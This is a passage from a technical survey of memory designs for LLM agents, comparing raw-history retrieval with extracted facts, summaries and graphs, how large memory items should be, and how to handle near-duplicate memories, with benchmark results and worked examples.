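RAW-RAG came first in six of the seven settings, but several margins are too small to matter. Its lead on LongMemEval-S is less than one question in 500. On LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini, both scores are about as high as a perfect system would get, because penfieldlabs found that 6.4 percent of the reference answers are wrong. It is safer to conclude that RAW-RAG's plain search matches the best memory systems on these two benchmarks and clearly beats them on MemoryAgentBench. MemMachine, its closest rival in three settings, also keeps the original conversation alongside the facts it extracts.

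Bao and colleagues also examined whether updating and deleting memories helps. They logged every decision Mem0 made while storing the benchmark conversations. Updates and deletions made up only 4.39 percent of its 33,902 decisions on LoCoMo and 2.46 percent of its 428,858 decisions on LongMemEval. Many of the proposed updates were duplicates or malformed, so updates and deletions that changed stored text made up only 1.90 and 1.34 percent of decisions. When the researchers turned every update into an addition and ignored every deletion, Mem0's accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 67.36 to 69.42 percent and did not fall on any type of question.

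This is good evidence that Mem0's updates were not worthwhile there, but LoCoMo is a mild test of updating because it has no category for questions about changed facts. MEME is harder. In its "cascade" questions, one change alters another fact through a rule stated elsewhere in the history. Given all the relevant sessions in order, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82 percent of these questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini answered 2 percent. A strong model can therefore work out the current state from raw text if it has the right sessions. In normal use, however, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 3.7 percent correctly with RAW-RAG, and no memory system raised its score above 9.2 percent. Neither approach reliably brings together the change, the rule and the affected fact.

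The most direct test of rewriting added three operations to RAW-RAG on MemoryAgentBench and kept the same embeddings, reranker and number of items passed to the reader.

| What the system searches | Accurate retrieval | Learning from examples | Long texts | Conflicting facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw windows | 67.85 | 47.68 | 31.74 | 46.00 | 48.32 |
| Atomic facts in place of the windows | 57.25 | 15.37 | 21.17 | 21.00 | 28.70 |
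| Windows with a summary attached | 67.53 | 45.89 | 29.62 | 27.00 | 42.51 |
| Windows linked in a graph | 65.42 | 46.49 | 31.74 | 26.50 | 42.54 |

In the atomic-facts version, a model wrote up to six statements per window, each at most 28 words long, and the system stored only those. This lowered the score by 19.62 points, partly because 15 short facts contain far less text than 15 windows. Another reason is that some tasks require learning from many labeled examples, and extraction can separate the inputs from their labels. The drop therefore reflects how poorly this kind of extraction suits this benchmark, and it might be smaller for a chat assistant.

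Adding summaries lowered the score by 5.81 points, even though each item kept its original text. For the graph, a model linked each window to related earlier ones. The search then began from 32 windows and passed them and all their neighbours to the reranker, which lowered the score by 5.78 points. In both cases the loss came almost entirely from the conflicting facts. On the other three abilities, the average loss was 1.4 points with the summaries and 1.2 with the graph. The conflicting facts come in numbered lists, where the fact with the higher number is the correct one, and RAW-RAG already stored each fact as a separate item. A rewrite could therefore improve little, and the added text or candidates could only compete with the right fact.

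The study also measures search and reading separately. RAW-RAG's plain search wins because it finds enough evidence more often. On MemoryAgentBench, it did so for 45 percent of the questions, compared with 40 percent for Mem0, the next best system. When the evidence was sufficient, readers answered 84 percent of questions correctly with RAW-RAG and 90 percent with EMem, which stores short self-contained statements. Those two figures cover different sets of questions, but such statements are probably easier to use than a passage of chat.

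A last test on MEME used the correct answers to pick the best items from each system's entire store. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.60 percent with the original evidence, about 57.5 with the stores of RAW-RAG and MemMachine, and between 31 and 52 with the other five. The gap does not measure lost information alone, because some of the five had overwritten items before the researchers exported them, and the selection and order of the items also affect the scores. The result still agrees with the tests in *Memory Tax*, which used other systems and benchmarks.

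### Rewriting the same lessons repeatedly

Agents can also rewrite what they learn from tasks. After each task, a model draws general lessons from the record of the attempt and revises the lessons already stored. Each revision builds on earlier revisions as well as on the latest record.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then wrote lessons from those puzzles and saw the correct solution at every step, so nothing false entered from outside. When it wrote the lessons in a single pass over all 19, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 52.6 percent by the tenth round. (The paper's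 abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54 percent of them, but its main text says 46 percent, which is closer to the plotted result.)

The researchers repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 after one round of updates and 38.5 after ten. They had selected puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which could explain a small drop on a second try but not the further fall between the first round and the tenth.

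The paper also tested restrictions on how the model could update its lessons. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2 percent when it could edit lessons freely, 50.0 percent when it could only append new ones, and 70.0 percent when the earlier lessons were also hidden as it wrote. Keeping the records of the attempts and writing no lessons gave 76.6 percent. Forbidding edits thus recovered 6.8 points and hiding the earlier lessons another 20, although the paper calls editing in place the most damaging single step. If a store is to include lessons, these results favor having the model write each one from the original records without seeing the previous lessons.

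More capable agents delayed the problem without escaping it. Four recent models had full control over their own memory, including the freedom to delete entries. All four improved at first and then declined:

| Model | No memory | Best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it, so lessons can still help after their usefulness has peaked. The paper identifies three causes of the decline. The model groups tasks that only look alike, it leaves out the conditions under which a lesson holds, and after a run of similar tasks it writes lessons that fit only those tasks.

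Raw records don't always work best here either. On household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 percent of the time without memory, 90 percent with all the records and at most 85 percent with lessons. But on everyday app tasks in AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with lessons from a method called ACE, succeeding 74 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best set of records. He et al. found similarly mixed results with Qwen3.5-4B. On customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 61 percent of the time without memory and 69 percent with raw records. It succeeded 78 percent of the time with G-Memory, which stores insights together with condensed records, but only 51 percent with the strategies written by ReasoningBank.

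### Questions that rewriting answers better

Some questions can only be answered by combining passages. One user asked for the average age of themselves, their parents and their grandparents, having mentioned the ages in three different conversations. A search of the raw history missed some of the ages, but PlugMem had already collected all five in one note and calculated the average, 59.6. Another user asked whether they had fixed a fence or trimmed their goats' hooves first. They had described one as "three weeks ago" and the other as "about two weeks ago", and the reader got the order wrong. SimpleMem had worked out both dates from the date of the conversation, so the order was clear.

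The case for storing a rewritten version is strongest for user preferences. In one example, a user asked for a study plan covering "two math-heavy fields" without naming them. Searching the raw history returned a school arithmetic problem about the number of pages in a book. OpenViking had saved a note that the user reads about astrophysics and quantum computing late at night, so the model planned for those fields. In Bao and colleagues' larger comparison, on 5,000 questions from PersonaMem-v2, RAW-RAG scored 49.62 percent. MemOS and EverMemOS, which both maintain a profile of the user, scored 50.72 and 53.25 percent.

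Each of these operations can also introduce errors. PlugMem inferred the wrong date for a festival and stored it in a note, and the reader repeated the error because it did not have the original turn to check against. When one user asked MAGMA to forget an interest, it correctly stored that the user no longer wanted recommendations about it. On another such request, it stored the retracted interest again as a fact, and the model then recommended antique maps to someone who had asked it to forget that they collect them.

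Rewriting also saves space in the context window. Zhou and colleagues found that some memory systems were competitive with raw history when the reader received very little text, but their advantage often shrank when every method had the same number of tokens. The best memory system also recognised more of the questions that could not be answered from the history (76.7 percent against 70.0 percent), but the difference was only two questions out of 30.

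Whether shorter items save money depends on how often people query the same history. In the LongMemEval-S runs with Luna, LightMem used about 52,000 tokens to build each store and then about 1,800 fewer per question than the raw search, so it would break even after roughly 30 questions. MemOS used about 588,000 tokens per store and saved about 1,500 per question, so it would need almost 400 questions.

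LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S favour direct lookup. He et al. tested a simple method that takes the two rarest words in a question and picks passages containing them. It scored 58.8 percent on LoCoMo and 46.2 on LongMemEval-S, where the full raw search scored 75.3 and 77.6. When lookup already answers most questions, a rewritten history can add few correct answers and could lose many. The rare-word method scored only 20.4 percent on MINT-Eval, where Mem-T and PlugMem had their clearest wins. Even there, Luna did best when it read the entire history, at 39.7 percent, so part of the raw search's shortfall on MINT-Eval comes from retrieving too little of the original text.

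### Why earlier papers ranked them the other way

Many papers introducing memory systems reported that their systems beat raw-history retrieval, often by a wide margin. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier evaluations and found that several of the raw baselines were weak. Mem0 tested passages from 128 to 8,192 tokens but never gave the reader model more than two. Nemori's baseline used 4,096-token passages, so each embedding mixed many subjects. Memora's baseline returned three passages. Other baselines, including those in xMemory and MemoryAgentBench, had no reranker.

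The effect can be larger than the differences those papers reported. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 reports 66.88 percent for its own system and 60.97 for raw retrieval, a gap of about six points. Under a matching short-answer test, RAW-RAG, which also searches the raw history, scored 85.78, almost 25 points above Mem0's raw retrieval baseline.

The review did not rerun the old baselines with one setting changed at a time, so it doesn't show how much each weakness contributed. RAW-RAG's own tests suggest that shallow retrieval matters most. Passing the reader model a single passage lowered its score on MemoryAgentBench by nearly 12 points, while varying passage size from 128 to 1,024 tokens made no significant difference. The embedding model can also determine the result. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, LightMem narrowly beat raw retrieval on LongMemEval-S, by 64.0 to 63.2 percent,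 when both used MiniLM, but raw retrieval rose to 78.0 percent with a newer embedding model.

Papers on memory systems often don't report a raw-history baseline. He and colleagues looked at the papers behind the systems they tested and several other influential ones, and found only three that reported one, not counting systems that were themselves designed as RAG. A claimed improvement over other memory systems is therefore little help in deciding whether to build a memory system.

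### Choosing what to store

For a new agent, raw history with a reranker is the better starting point. It suits questions that name their subject and answers that depend on an exact amount, date or phrase. The answering model must be able to tell old facts from new ones, so a small or cheap model may do better with facts prepared by a stronger model. Raw history is also safer if the answering model is likely to change. When He and colleagues kept each store fixed and switched the answering model, the scores of many memory systems changed more than those of the raw search.

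Rewriting is worth testing when the agent has to infer preferences, when the context is small, or when people will ask many questions about the same history. It can also help with material that doesn't read like a question, such as code changes. MemOS turned each change into a dated sentence, which let it find the version of a software package that a search of the raw text had missed.

An agent can also keep both the raw history and a rewritten version. He et al. let three memory systems search the raw history alongside their own stored items and reranked the results together. With Qwen3.6-27B, SimpleMem rose from 73.6 to 82.8 percent on LongMemEval-S, slightly above the raw-history baseline with two searches. MemoryOS rose from 48.2 to 53.0 percent on PersonaMem-v2, more than four points above that baseline. Mem-T gained 5.0 points on LongMemEval-S, close to but still below the baseline,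 and 6.9 points on PersonaMem-v2, just above it.

Keeping both versions makes deletion harder. If Ruth asks the agent to forget her operation, it has to remove the original message and every fact, summary and link that a model derived from it. This is practical only if each rewritten item records which turns it came from.

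## Choosing how much one memory item should hold

A designer who stores the raw history still has to decide where to divide it. An item can be a single turn, a few turns on one subject or an entire session, and a system that rewrites the history can make items as small as one fact. Small items are easy to match with a specific query but leave out the context that explains them. Making items large enough to include that context also brings in text the query doesn't need.

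### One conversation cut four ways

Suppose Ruth has this session with her agent on 12 August. Each turn is one message from her plus the agent's reply.

| Turn | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth asks where to stay near the river in Porto. The agent suggests a hotel and then a guesthouse, Casa Azul. | 120 |
| 2 | She asks whether "the second one" has a lift. It does, but not to the top floor. | 40 |
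| 3 | "Then that's my choice, as long as I'm not at the top." The agent agrees to remember this. | 40 |
| 4 | She asks how to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet and gets a long explanation. | 310 |
| 5 | She asks how to keep only the newest row and gets another. | 260 |
| 6 | She asks for a birthday message to her sister, and the agent writes one. | 230 |

In September she writes, "Book the place I chose in Porto." The agent needs turns 1 to 3.

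If the store holds single turns, a search will easily find turn 1, which names Porto. Turn 3 contains her choice and her condition but mentions neither Porto nor the guesthouse, so a search can't easily distinguish it from her other choices. The agent may retrieve two places and be unable to tell which one she wanted.

If the store holds topical segments, turns 1 to 3 form one item of 200 tokens, so a match on "Porto" in turn 1 also retrieves turns 2 and 3.

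A whole-session item also contains all three turns, but 800 of its 1,000 tokens are about spreadsheets and a birthday. Its embedding reflects that mixture, so a session entirely about her sister's trip to Porto could outrank it. It also takes up as much of the context window as five 200-token segments.

A store of single facts might hold "Ruth chose Casa Azul for her stay in Porto", which ranks well and takes about 15 tokens. The model has also worked out what "the second one" meant. But it may have saved her condition separately, as "Ruth does not want a room on the top floor", which has much less in common with her request.

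Smaller items don't let the reader see a larger share of the history. Dividing T tokens of history into items of s tokens gives N = T/s items, and a reader with room for B tokens can take k = B/s of them. Therefore

k / N = B / T

With 120,000 tokens of history and room for 4,000, the reader receives one thirtieth of the store whatever the item size. Item size still matters because it affects how well the retriever ranks items and how many of them must rank well. If each of Ruth's three turns independently has an 80 percent chance of reaching the top-k, all three reach it only 51 percent of the time. A single segment containing all three does better even if its chance of reaching the top-k is only 75 percent.

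### Turns, topical segments and whole sessions

*On Memory Construction and Retrieval for Personalized Conversational Agents* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares these sizes directly. Its system, SeCom, gives GPT-4 a session with numbered turns, and GPT-4 returns the first and last turn of each topical segment. Every turn goes into exactly one segment.

SeCom then uses a smaller model, LLMLingua-2, to delete words that add little, keeping about 75 percent of the tokens for indexing. The researchers compressed the turns and sessions the same way, so the comparison below reflects item size rather than compression.

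BM25 or the embedding model MPNet retrieved the memory items, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions from them, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 100. On LoCoMo, GPT-3.5-Turbo could receive about 4,000 tokens of retrieved items, or roughly 55 turns, 10 segments or 5 sessions. The limit was about 1,000 tokens on Long-MT-Bench+, which the researchers built by joining shorter conversations.

| Benchmark and retriever | Turns | Segments | Sessions |
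|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, BM25 | 65.58 | 71.57 | 63.16 |
| LoCoMo, MPNet | 57.99 | 69.33 | 51.18 |
| Long-MT-Bench+, BM25 | 82.85 | 86.67 | 81.27 |
| Long-MT-Bench+, MPNet | 84.91 | 88.81 | 73.38 |

Segments scored highest in all four comparisons and depended least on the retriever. Switching from BM25 to MPNet on LoCoMo lowered scores by about 2 points for segments, about 8 for turns and 12 for sessions. Sessions exceeded the token limit on Long-MT-Bench+, because a single session there has about 4,000 tokens. The reader therefore received about four times as much text with sessions as with segments, but its answers were worse.

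Segments score much higher on LoCoMo when they are compressed. Without compression, their score with MPNet dropped from 69.33 to 59.87, less than two points above the score for compressed turns. On Long-MT-Bench+, the drop was only 1.3 points. Compression deletes filler, which made relevant segments more similar to the query and irrelevant ones less similar, but it helped consistently only when more than half of the tokens remained.

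Scores also depend on how well the segment boundaries are chosen. On LoCoMo with MPNet, GPT-4's segments scored 69.33, those from the smaller Mistral-7B scored 66.37, and those from a much smaller RoBERTa model scored 61.84. Using a small segmenter can be worse than not segmenting at all. On Long-MT-Bench+, the RoBERTa segments scored 81.52, while plain turns scored 84.91.

The advantage of segments over turns may also be smaller than it appears in the table. GPT-4 wrote the table's LoCoMo questions, one session at a time, because the benchmark's own questions were not yet public. On the official questions, again with MPNet, segments led turns by only 2.7 points (84.21 against 81.52), while sessions stayed well behind at 74.20.

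GPT-3.5-Turbo is also far weaker than current readers. A newer model would probably be less affected by the irrelevant text in a session, so sessions may trail segments by less today. But segments also did better when Pan and colleagues measured the search on its own, and that advantage doesn't depend on the reader.

### Passages, facts and summaries with added noise

An earlier comparison covered rewritten items as well. Zeng, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents*, stored the same documents in five forms:

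- passages of up to 1,000 tokens
- triples, such as "Moneybomb; coined in; 2007"
- atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each
- summaries
- a mixture of all four

GPT-4o-mini answered about 200 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows results for four of the datasets, with a single search per question. QuALITY is a multiple-choice reading comprehension test, so its column gives accuracy. The other columns give F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. NarrativeQA asks about long stories.

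| Stored form | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 76.9 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 76.0 |
| Triples | 74.1 | 41.1 | 22.0 | 61.5 |
| Atomic facts | 77.2 | 42.9 | 27.5 | 71.5 |
| Summaries | 74.8 | 44.9 | 32.9 | 76.0 |
| Mixture | 77.1 | 44.7 | 29.9 | 78.0 |

Triples did badly on stories and reading comprehension, where the answer often depends on more than one relation between two names. On HotpotQA and LoCoMo, the forms differed by less than five points, which is a small difference with 200 questions. The mixture came first or second on five of the six datasets.

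Zeng and colleagues then added growing numbers of noise documents to HotpotQA and LoCoMo and retrieved 100 items each time. Performance declined for every form, but more slowly for passages than for triples and summaries. The mixture scored highest throughout. It probably benefits from storing the same evidence in up to four forms, since each form is another chance to rank well.

The test is less useful for choosing an item size than it looks. Retrieving 100 items of each kind favours the larger ones, because 100 passages contain much more text than 100 triples, even with the reader's input capped at 4,000 tokens. HotpotQA questions came with only about 1,400 tokens of text on average, so the search had almost nothing to leave out until the researchers added noise. The added documents were random rather than on the topic of the evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test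 harder kinds of noise.

### Facts as items and facts as search keys

Wu and colleagues tested item size on LongMemEval-M, the longer version of their benchmark. Given the same number of tokens, GPT-4o answered better from single turns than from whole sessions, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well with either. Replacing the original text with extracted facts or summaries lowered accuracy, except on questions that combine several sessions, where facts helped. The researchers suggest that extraction puts the same kind of information into the same form each time, which makes it easier to find and compare.

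They also varied the search key but still gave the reader the original text. The table gives percentages for the top five items, with GPT-4o as the reader.

| Reader sees | Search key | Evidence recalled | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | The turn | 58.2 | 61.5 |
| Turns | Extracted facts | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| Turns | Turn and facts | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Sessions | The session | 70.6 | 67.0 |
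| Sessions | Extracted facts | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Sessions | Session and facts | 73.2 | 71.4 |

Sessions appear to do better here because the comparison fixes the number of items rather than the number of tokens. Five sessions contain about 15,000 tokens, far more than five turns. With the combined key, ten turns gave 72.0 percent correct answers, slightly more than five sessions did. The recall figures also can't be compared across item sizes, because a session counts as found no matter where in it the evidence is.

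Adding facts to the key helped whether each item held a turn or a session. Averaged over all settings, it raised recall by about 6.5 percentage points (a relative gain of 9.4 percent) and accuracy by about 3.2 points (5.4 percent). Accuracy rose more for turns (4.6 points) than for sessions (1.8), as one would expect if the facts supply context that a short item lacks.

Wu and colleagues found that facts alone were usually a worse key than the original text. Sun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because SimpleMem, which extracts facts, found the evidence more often than a plain search of the full dialogue did. But they compared two whole systems, while Wu and colleagues changed only the key, so Wu and colleagues' result is better evidence about facts as keys.

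According to both studies, storing extracted facts loses information. Sun and colleagues checked how many words of the reference answers still appeared in the memory store, and the extracted facts lost 14.5 percent more of these words than the original dialogue did. In one case, extraction dropped the word "trans" from a description.

"One fact" also varies in size. In the conversations Sun and colleagues examined, people sometimes named the Pomodoro technique and sometimes described it as 25 minutes on and 5 minutes off. A model using a fixed extraction prompt did not identify these as the same thing, so it recorded them at different levels of detail. Their system, TriMem, revises its extraction prompt after analysing wrong answers. It also stores each fact with the identifiers of its source dialogue, so it can search the facts and give the reader the original words.

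### How much conversation the writing model reads at once

When a model extracts the items, the result also depends on how much conversation it reads at a time. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) joined LongMemEval sessions before passing them to Mem0. As they joined more sessions, Mem0 stored fewer items and fewer total tokens from the same conversations. More of the evidence was missing or incomplete, and accuracy fell.

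One likely reason is that a model asked for the important facts writes about as many whether it reads one session or four. The details that matter to a later query are often minor, so the model would omit them first.

This affects how well a benchmark score predicts performance in real use. LongMemEval sessions average about 2,100 tokens, while Cai and colleagues cite an average of more than 5,400 tokens per request in practice. A team that tests Mem0 on short sessions and then deploys it for long ones could get a less detailed memory than the one it tested. Passing the model a fixed amount of dialogue at a time should reduce the problem. TriMem does this with windows of 40 turns, each overlapping the previous one by two turns.

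### Why passage size hardly mattered in RAW-RAG

Pan and colleagues found that item size made a large difference, but Bao and colleagues found that passage size made almost none in RAW-RAG, their plain search of the raw history. The table gives RAW-RAG's scores on MemoryAgentBench.

| Passage size (tokens) | Accurate retrieval | Learning from examples | Long texts | Conflicting facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
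| 128 | 70.50 | 46.89 | 28.93 | 46.00 | 48.08 |
| 256 (default) | 67.85 | 47.68 | 31.74 | 46.00 | 48.32 |
| 512 | 65.68 | 49.27 | 32.49 | 46.00 | 48.36 |
| 1,024 | 66.28 | 48.08 | 31.79 | 46.00 | 48.04 |

Changes in the individual scores cancel out in the average. Compared with the default, passages of 128 tokens scored 2.7 points higher on accurate retrieval and 2.8 lower on long texts. The score for conflicting facts, which makes up a quarter of the average, stayed the same, probably because RAW-RAG stores each of those facts as a separate item whatever the passage size. The gain in retrieval is some reason to prefer small passages when users mostly ask for single details, even though the average did not improve.

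Bao and colleagues also tested a narrower range of sizes than the SeCom experiments did. A LoCoMo turn in the SeCom experiments has about 70 tokens, roughly half the length of Bao and colleagues' smallest passage, and a Long-MT-Bench+ session is about four times as long as their largest. The narrower range can't be the whole explanation, because LoCoMo sessions have only about 800 tokens and still scored 8 points below segments with BM25 retrieval.

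The rest of the difference probably comes from the search. SeCom ranks items with BM25 or embeddings alone, so one relevant sentence in a mixed session has little effect on the ranking. RAW-RAG's reranker processes each candidate together with the question, so it is more likely to detect that sentence. If RAW-RAG also kept its default of 15 passages at every size, the answering model received under 2,000 tokens with the smallest passages and about 15,000 with the largest, and the extra text could have made up for less precise items. This explanation fits both results, but neither paper tested it. The main SeCom comparison did not include a reranker or fixed-size passages, and Bao and colleagues did not try topical segments.

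Fixed-size passages have one weakness that segments avoid, which is that a cut can fall in the middle of the evidence. Suppose passages of L tokens overlap by o tokens, and the evidence is a continuous stretch of e tokens that is longer than the overlap but fits in a passage. If it starts at a random point, the chance that at least one passage contains all of it is

P(whole) = (L − e) / (L − o)

Bao and colleagues overlapped passages by one eighth of their length. A 100-token stretch of text would then fall entirely within one passage 25 percent of the time with 128-token passages, 70 percent with 256 and 92 percent with 512. With 1,024-token passages it always would, because it is shorter than the overlap. Retrieval was nevertheless most accurate with 128-token passages, so either most of the evidence was shorter than 100 tokens or the search usually returned both parts of the split text.

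### Searching one unit and reading another

A memory can use different units for searching and reading. It can search small items, which match a specific query well, and then give the reader the text around them.

Zeng and colleagues used the retrieved items to locate the original documents, then gave those documents to the reader. The documents worked better on tasks that need broad context, while the retrieved items alone worked better on HotpotQA and LoCoMo.

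RAW-RAG also uses a larger unit for reading, because it expands its windows to complete turns. On LongMemEval, this tripled the text from about 3,800 to 11,400 tokens per question. When Bao and colleagues turned the expansion off, accuracy rose from 87.53 to 89.20 percent on LongMemEval but fell from 39.30 to 38.21 percent on MEME. The LongMemEval gain came from questions about time and updated facts, while questions that combine sessions got slightly worse. Part of these differences is chance, because the researchers generated all the answers again. Automatically adding the complete turn did not reliably improve accuracy enough to justify the extra text, at least where the assistant's replies are long.

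Threader, the system that Cai and colleagues propose, divides conversations into topical segments. A small model classifies each new turn as continuing the current segment or starting a new one, which avoids SeCom's calls to GPT-4. At query time, Threader selects candidate segments, scores the individual messages inside them, and returns the best segments whole. It also embeds the user's messages and the assistant's separately, so that a long reply does not obscure the relevant remark.

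Threader beat the best of seven other systems on LongMemEval by 3.33 percent with GPT-5-nano as the reader and by 6.84 percent with GPT-5-mini. None of the seven simply searched fixed-size passages, and Threader's small model was trained partly on LongMemEval's own session boundaries. The result is therefore better evidence for keeping the original text than for cutting it by topic.

Cao, He and Tan (2026), in *HiGMem*, go the other way, using large units to find small ones. Their system keeps every turn and groups related turns into events, each with a short summary and links to its turns. It works in these steps:

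1. When a turn arrives, a model adds keywords and other labels to it, compares it with the most similar events, and attaches it to one or more of them or starts a new one.
2. When a query arrives, a search finds the ten most similar turns and the ten most similar events.
3. For each of those events, a model uses the summary to predict which of the linked turns could answer the query.
4. The model filters all the turns found in steps 2 and 3, and the reader gets only those that remain.

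The summary helps the system find turns like Ruth's "that's my choice", which belong to an event about Porto but which a direct search would miss. The system also keeps the original words, so a detail missing from the summary can still reach the reader.

The table compares HiGMem with A-Mem on LoCoMo. Recall and precision are calculated over turns and averaged across questions. In the flat version, a search retrieves 100 turns and the same model filters them without using events.

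| System | Turns read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99.8 | 0.010 | 0.750 | 0.37 |
| A-Mem, first 8 turns only | 8 | 0.059 | 0.385 | not reported |
| Flat search with model filter | 22.7 | 0.065 | 0.703 | 0.46 |
| HiGMem | 8.1 | 0.191 | 0.724 | 0.49 |

HiGMem finds almost as much of the evidence as A-Mem with about a twelfth of the turns. Most of the improvement in F1 seems to come from letting a model choose the turns, since the flat version already reaches 0.46. Adding events raises F1 by another 0.03 and cuts the number of turns by almost two thirds. Removing the event layer from HiGMem itself lowered recall from 0.72 to 0.55.

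HiGMem selects a short list of turns, but it used about 54 million GPT-4o-mini tokens to store the conversations and select those turns, compared with 12 million for A-Mem. It also took 15.6 seconds to store each turn, compared with 6.4 for A-Mem. HiGMem saves money when a more expensive model writes the answers. With GPT-5 writing them, the researchers estimate a total cost of $6.43 for HiGMem and $17.43 for A-Mem.

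HiGMem scored lower than A-Mem on LoCoMo's questions about time (an F1 of 0.34 against 0.39) and on DialSim, a benchmark of television dialogue with many speakers (0.42 against 0.49). On DialSim, HiGMem kept fewer than four turns per question, so it may have discarded too much.

### A procedure for choosing a size

For most new systems, the choice can start from RAW-RAG's default and change only when tests on the agent's own queries give a reason.

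1. Store the original text in passages of about 256 tokens, end them at turn boundaries where possible, and use a reranker. Save the session, date and position of each passage so that the program can fetch its neighbours later.
2. Collect about 200 queries like those the agent will receive, and mark the turns that each answer needs. If one turn is nearly always enough, topical segments have little to offer. If answers often depend on several turns in a row, as in Ruth's request, larger units are worth testing.
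3. Compare smaller and larger passages at the same number of tokens. A limit of 4,000 tokens allows 31 passages of 128 tokens, 15 of 256 or 3 of 1,024. Count how many of the marked turns appear in the retrieved text, because that measure means the same thing at every size. With 200 queries, a difference of two or three points is only four to six queries and no reason to switch.
4. Read the failures before changing the index. If the search found the right turn but the reader couldn't interpret it, add the neighbouring turns to what the reader sees. If the right sentence was buried in a long passage, search smaller pieces or add extracted facts to the key, and keep giving the reader the original text.
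5. Try topical segments or an event layer if many failures remain. Compare them with fixed-size passages under the same reranker and token limit, and include the cost of the extra model calls.
6. Run the final test on sessions as long and as mixed as those that users actually produce. This matters most if a model writes the items, since what it keeps can shrink as the sessions grow.

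## Handling repeated memories

An agent's memory store ends up with several items that carry much the same information, whatever the size of the items. Document collections usually have less of this problem. An encyclopedia has one article per subject and editors who remove copies, while an agent's history records the same people returning to the same subjects for months. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes such a history as one connected stream in which many passages are near-duplicates. In one LoCoMo conversation, Gina says in January that she has lost her job at DoorDash. She mentions the loss again later, and then talks about the online clothing shop she opened afterwards. A search for when she lost the job matches all of these passages, but only the January one gives the date.

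Agents add copies of their own when they save a summary next to the original text, or save the same constraint after every task. Few of these copies match word for word. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) looked for duplicates among 13,197 prompts that people typed to a chatbot. Exact matching identified 5.8 percent as duplicates, while a looser method that compares three-word sequences identified 31.3 percent. In 22 million passages from standard retrieval benchmarks, exact copies made up only 0.16 percent of the text. The paper's 80 percent figure for chats counts the old turns a program sends again with every new message, so it doesn't measure copies in a memory store.

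### How copies fill the top-k

Suppose Ruth has asked for vegetarian food six times and mentioned a sesame allergy once. She now asks, "What should I tell the restaurant about my diet?" If all six vegetarian items score above the allergy, a top-5 search returns five versions of her vegetarian preference and omits the allergy. A better relevance score may not help, because all six items are relevant. Raising the limit to seven would include the allergy, but only until she asks for vegetarian food again. People tend to repeat facts that come up often, so a fact they mention only once is less likely to be retrieved, even if it is serious.

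*Recall What Is Missing* gives an example from LoCoMo in which the question is which of Deborah's family and friends have died. The ordinary search returned several memories about her father and one about another woman's mother, but nothing about her friend Karlie.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The classic remedy is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein published in 1998 for ranking documents and writing summaries. It picks items one at a time and lowers an item's score if it resembles one already picked. The next item is the one with the highest value of

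λ · sim(item, query) − (1 − λ) · max sim(item, j), where j ranges over the items already picked

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary ranking by relevance.

Take two near-copies with query similarities of 0.90 and 0.89 and a similarity of 0.95 to each other. A third item has a query similarity of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.30 to the first copy. Plain top-2 returns both copies. With λ = 0.5, the formula also picks the first copy first, because nothing has been picked yet and it is the most relevant. The scores for second place are then:

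| Candidate | Relevance part | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.445 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | −0.03 |
| Third item | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.20 |

The formula returns the first copy and the third item, so the reader gets two facts instead of one. It would return the second copy instead of the third item only if λ were above about 0.77.

Now suppose the second item is a correction instead of a copy. The first item is "I see the surgeon on 14 May", the second is "I see the surgeon on 21 May", and the third is "The surgeon wants my old scans". Ruth asks when her appointment is. The two dated sentences differ by one number, so their similarities could easily be the same as before, in which case the formula again drops the second item. The reader then gets the old date, with no sign that it changed. Plain top-2 would have returned both dates, and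 a reader that could see when each was saved would probably have chosen the right one.

If the correction had scored 0.90 and the outdated original 0.89, the formula would have kept the correction and dropped the original. Which version is kept therefore depends on a difference of 0.01 that is unrelated to which is true. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is also large enough for irrelevant items to be selected. An item with a query similarity of only 0.20 and no similarity to the first item scores 0.10, which is higher than the correction's score.

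### Picking what the selected items still lack

*Recall What Is Missing* proposes a newer method, MemPursuit, which compares each candidate with the whole set of items picked so far. It works on the embeddings that the search already has:

1. Pick the item closest to the query.
2. Find the weighted average of the picked items' vectors that comes closest to the query's vector. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
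3. Subtract that average from the query's vector. The remainder, called the residual, represents what the picked items don't yet cover.
4. Pick the item whose vector best matches the residual, and repeat from step 2.

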